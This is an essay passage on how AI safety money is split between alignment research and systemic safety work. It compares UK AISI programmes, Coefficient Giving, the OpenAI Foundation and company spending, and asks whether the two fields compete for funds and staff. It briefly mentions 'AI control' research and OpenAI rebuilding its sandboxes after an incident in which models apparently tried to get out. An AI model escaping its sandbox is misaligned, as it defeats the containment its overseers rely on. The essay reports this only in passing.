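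The Alignment Project began in July 2025 with over £15 million. By February 2026, UK AISI had raised the total to £27 million and announced 60 awards. UK AISI described the £27 million as "available" then, but in *The Alignment Project* it says it awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects.

Much of the £27 million comes from partners outside the British government, including public bodies in Canada and Australia, several charities, Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft. OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), as it announced in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. The other partners' shares are not public, so the total doesn't show how much the British government itself values alignment research.

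| | Systemic safety grants | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | May 2024 | July 2025 |
| Budget | Up to £8.5 million, with £4 million in the first phase | Over £15 million, later £27 million |
| Source of money | UK government | Governments, charities and companies |
| Largest grant | £200,000 | £1 million |
| Applications | Over 300 | Over 800 |
| Shortlist | 82 | 101 |
| First awards | 20 | 60 |

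Alignment received nearly seven times as much as systemic safety (£27 million against £4 million), or less than twice as much if one compares the budgets at launch (£15 million against £8.5 million). Applicants to each programme had about a 7% chance of being funded. The Alignment Project was open to researchers worldwide, while applicants for systemic safety grants had to be based in the UK, though they could have partners abroad. Some of the gap therefore comes from larger grants and a larger pool of applicants.

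The two programmes also overlap. At least five of the 20 systemic projects are about how AI agents behave or make decisions, including one on cooperation between agents and one on how an AI system should handle hard choices. The Alignment Project, meanwhile, is paying the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris and their colleagues to design institutions and "rules of the game" around AI systems in use.

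If a quarter of each programme's money paid for the other kind of work, alignment would receive about £21 million and outside controls about £10 million, and the ratio would fall from nearly seven to one to about two to one. The quarter is a guess for the Alignment Project, but for the systemic programme it matches the share of projects, five out of 20.

### The largest private funders

Both programmes are small compared with Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which is funded mostly by the philanthropists Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) calls it the biggest funder of AI safety by far. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit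 over $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

Coefficient gives no separate sum there for governance and policy. Its technical safety team made more than $150 million of grants in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page recruiting trainees for the team. Subtraction can't give a reliable figure for the governance share. Manifund adds up $409 million of grants in 2025 from two of Coefficient's public lists, $58 million more than the $351 million, but the lists omit some grants, and one covers global catastrophic risks in general.

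Coefficient's main division is between technical work and governance, which is not the same as the division between models and what surrounds them. Three of its largest recent grants show the difference:

- Resolution, a new organisation for rigorous alignment research, received $160 million. At the exchange rate OpenAI used, that is more than four times the whole Alignment Project.
- Redwood Research is due to receive more than $70 million over two years. It studies alignment, but it also pioneered "AI control", which looks for ways to use a model safely even if it is misaligned.
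- Epoch AI received $68 million over three years to track the progress of AI, which could inform either kind of work.

Only the first is clearly alignment funding. Coefficient's governance programme is also mixed, because its *Request for Proposals* covers policy, law and international coordination as well as "technical AI governance", which can include engineering.

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, divides the two differently, treating alignment as one part of resilience. Its "AI resilience" programme covers biological threats, cybersecurity, AI's effects on young people, and model safety. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the programme, recalls in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the early OpenAI team thought a good outcome depended primarily on solving alignment. He calls alignment critical but "only one part of the puzzle".

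That conciliatory reply comes from someone with a lot of money to allocate. In June 2026 the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants, and it plans to put $25 billion into resilience and medical research in the coming years. Manifund notes that the foundation had not published a list of the resilience grants by November 1, so outsiders can't see how much went to models and to everything else. Manifund estimates $250 million for all of 2026, but that figure is partly guesswork.

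Some smaller funders clearly favour institutions. The Astralis Foundation, which supports international cooperation and governance as well as safety research, hopes to raise about $100 million in 2026. Humanity AI (2026), a funder concerned with AI's effects on schools, work and culture, is offering $10 million to American nonprofits whose communities want a say in how AI is built and used. Counts of "AI safety" money would probably never include this kind of programme, although it pays for part of the sociotechnical system.

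### What companies spend

The biggest gap in the figures is the money AI companies spend on their own models. OpenAI says it invests "heavily" in alignment and safety research but gives no amount. Outside the company, it has committed more to societal defenses than to alignment research. In September 2026 it committed $1 billion to helping essential services defend themselves against cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). That is more than 130 times its grant to the Alignment Project. But the help includes AI tools and training, which may cost OpenAI much less than their stated value, and the comparison leaves out its internal alignment work.

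Internal spending could easily exceed every grant described so far. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's share filing, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. If 1% of that went to alignment research, that would be $8 billion spread over years. The true share could be much smaller or larger.

The spending would be hard to divide even with full access to a company's books. When OpenAI rebuilt its sandboxes after the July incident, for example, it was paying for an outside control, but the engineers also learned how its models behave when they try to get out.

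### Whether the two compete for money

Byrnes told Casper that the two kinds of work were obviously not competing. For money, this depends on where it comes from.

Alignment research and systemic safety research compete for money when the budget is fixed. If a public institute has £10 million to award this year, the more it spends on studies of training methods, the less it has for studies of hospital incidents. Nothing the UK's AI Security Institute has published shows that the Alignment Project took money from the systemic programme, but the government's part of the funding for both could have been spent on other things.

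Other funding was available to only one of the two fields. OpenAI gave its £5.6 million specifically for alignment research, and said the grant would let the fund support more of the proposals that experts had already vetted. If the awards averaged £450,000, the grant paid for about 12 of them. Without it, those projects might have gone unfunded, but researchers studying workplace hazards would not have received any more money. Similarly, an alignment theorist could not have won Humanity AI's grants. NVIDIA has promised British researchers computing power worth $250 million over five years for work on the safety and security of AI agents, but computing power is of little use for research based on interviews with nurses, for example.

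Some governance groups also have to turn down money that alignment researchers can take. A group that wants strict rules for AI companies loses credibility if those companies pay its staff. Astralis therefore accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient, which also invests in AI safety businesses, donates its shares in them to a malaria charity by default so that its policy funding stays independent of their profits.

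This restriction may matter more as AI makes people rich. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Alina Maria Stan (2026) reported a projection by Coefficient's chief executive that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, across all causes, if Anthropic and OpenAI went public. According to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares, and its seven founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. With that much new money, funders could spend more on alignment without spending less on governance. But Stan warns that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on the companies' value, and this is a bigger problem for watchdogs than for mathematicians working on alignment.

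### Whether they compete for people

Coefficient says that it is limited mainly by staff time, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. In spring 2026, Coefficient's Luke Muehlhauser estimated in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that a new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in their first year. Without that grantmaker, he wrote, the money would usually sit in an account for another year.

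A commenter found this hard to believe and named five organisations that could each use another $10 million well. Muehlhauser replied that such groups may want a wider mix of donors, may be waiting for staff to review them, or may have worthwhile plans that fall short of Coefficient's standard for value per dollar. The last reason suggests that Coefficient holds back some of its money by choice, in the hope of finding something better, rather than for lack of people.

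When staff time is the limit, the two kinds of work can compete even if there is plenty of money. A grantmaker who spends three months finding someone to start an alignment institute can't use that time to find someone to start an incident-reporting service. Muehlhauser says that creating new organisations takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications. That would be a problem for both projects, but it is probably a bigger one for work with fewer established organisations.

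The researchers are less interchangeable. In 2026 Coefficient approved $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medalist, set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Few of them would otherwise have worked on systemic safety. The systemic grants went to specialists in fields such as healthcare, law and transport, most of whom would be poorly suited to work on alignment theory.

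Competition is more likely for people who could do either kind of work, such as security engineers, economists and experienced managers, and pay matters in hiring them. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution says it pays well above what nonprofits and universities normally offer, though it won't match the equity that leading AI companies give their staff. About a third of its grant, $52 million, depends partly on whether it manages to hire. Its leader, Geoffrey Irving, was chief scientist of the AI Security Institute when it launched the Alignment Project, so private alignment money has already attracted a senior person from a public body that funds both kinds of work.

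This kind of shortage takes years to fix because it requires training people. Spending on training may therefore reduce the competition more than increasing either research budget.

### Unequal sums and equal necessity

A funder can spend unequal amounts on alignment and other sociotechnical safety work and still believe that both are necessary. Alignment research needs expensive researchers and a lot of computing power, while a study of how hospitals report incidents needs mostly interviews. Similarly, a town may spend a thousand times as much on water pipes as on chlorine, even though safe drinking water requires both. Equal budgets would not show that a funder had found the right balance.

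The figures also leave out much of the spending that protects people. Companies pay for email scanners out of their IT budgets, hospitals employ their own safety staff, and governments fund courts and regulators, but hardly anyone records this as AI safety spending. A full count might show that society spends far more on outside controls than on alignment, although most of those controls were not designed with AI in mind.

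Past spending also does not show what the next pound would achieve, which can differ greatly from a field's overall importance. What it achieves can depend on who gives it. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, Coefficient says it can typically point outside donors to grants that are two to five times as cost-effective as its main donor's marginal spending on AI safety, partly because that donor is badly placed to support some groups. Coefficient wants to attract those outside donors, so it benefits from a high estimate.

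Comparing the projects that narrowly missed out would give better evidence. The AI Security Institute shortlisted 41 alignment proposals and 62 systemic ones that were not among its first awards. If one panel judged both groups by how much harm each project might prevent per pound, the institute would have some idea where to spend its next million pounds. The panel would still have to judge how likely models are to be misaligned and how well existing controls work, and its members might disagree about both.
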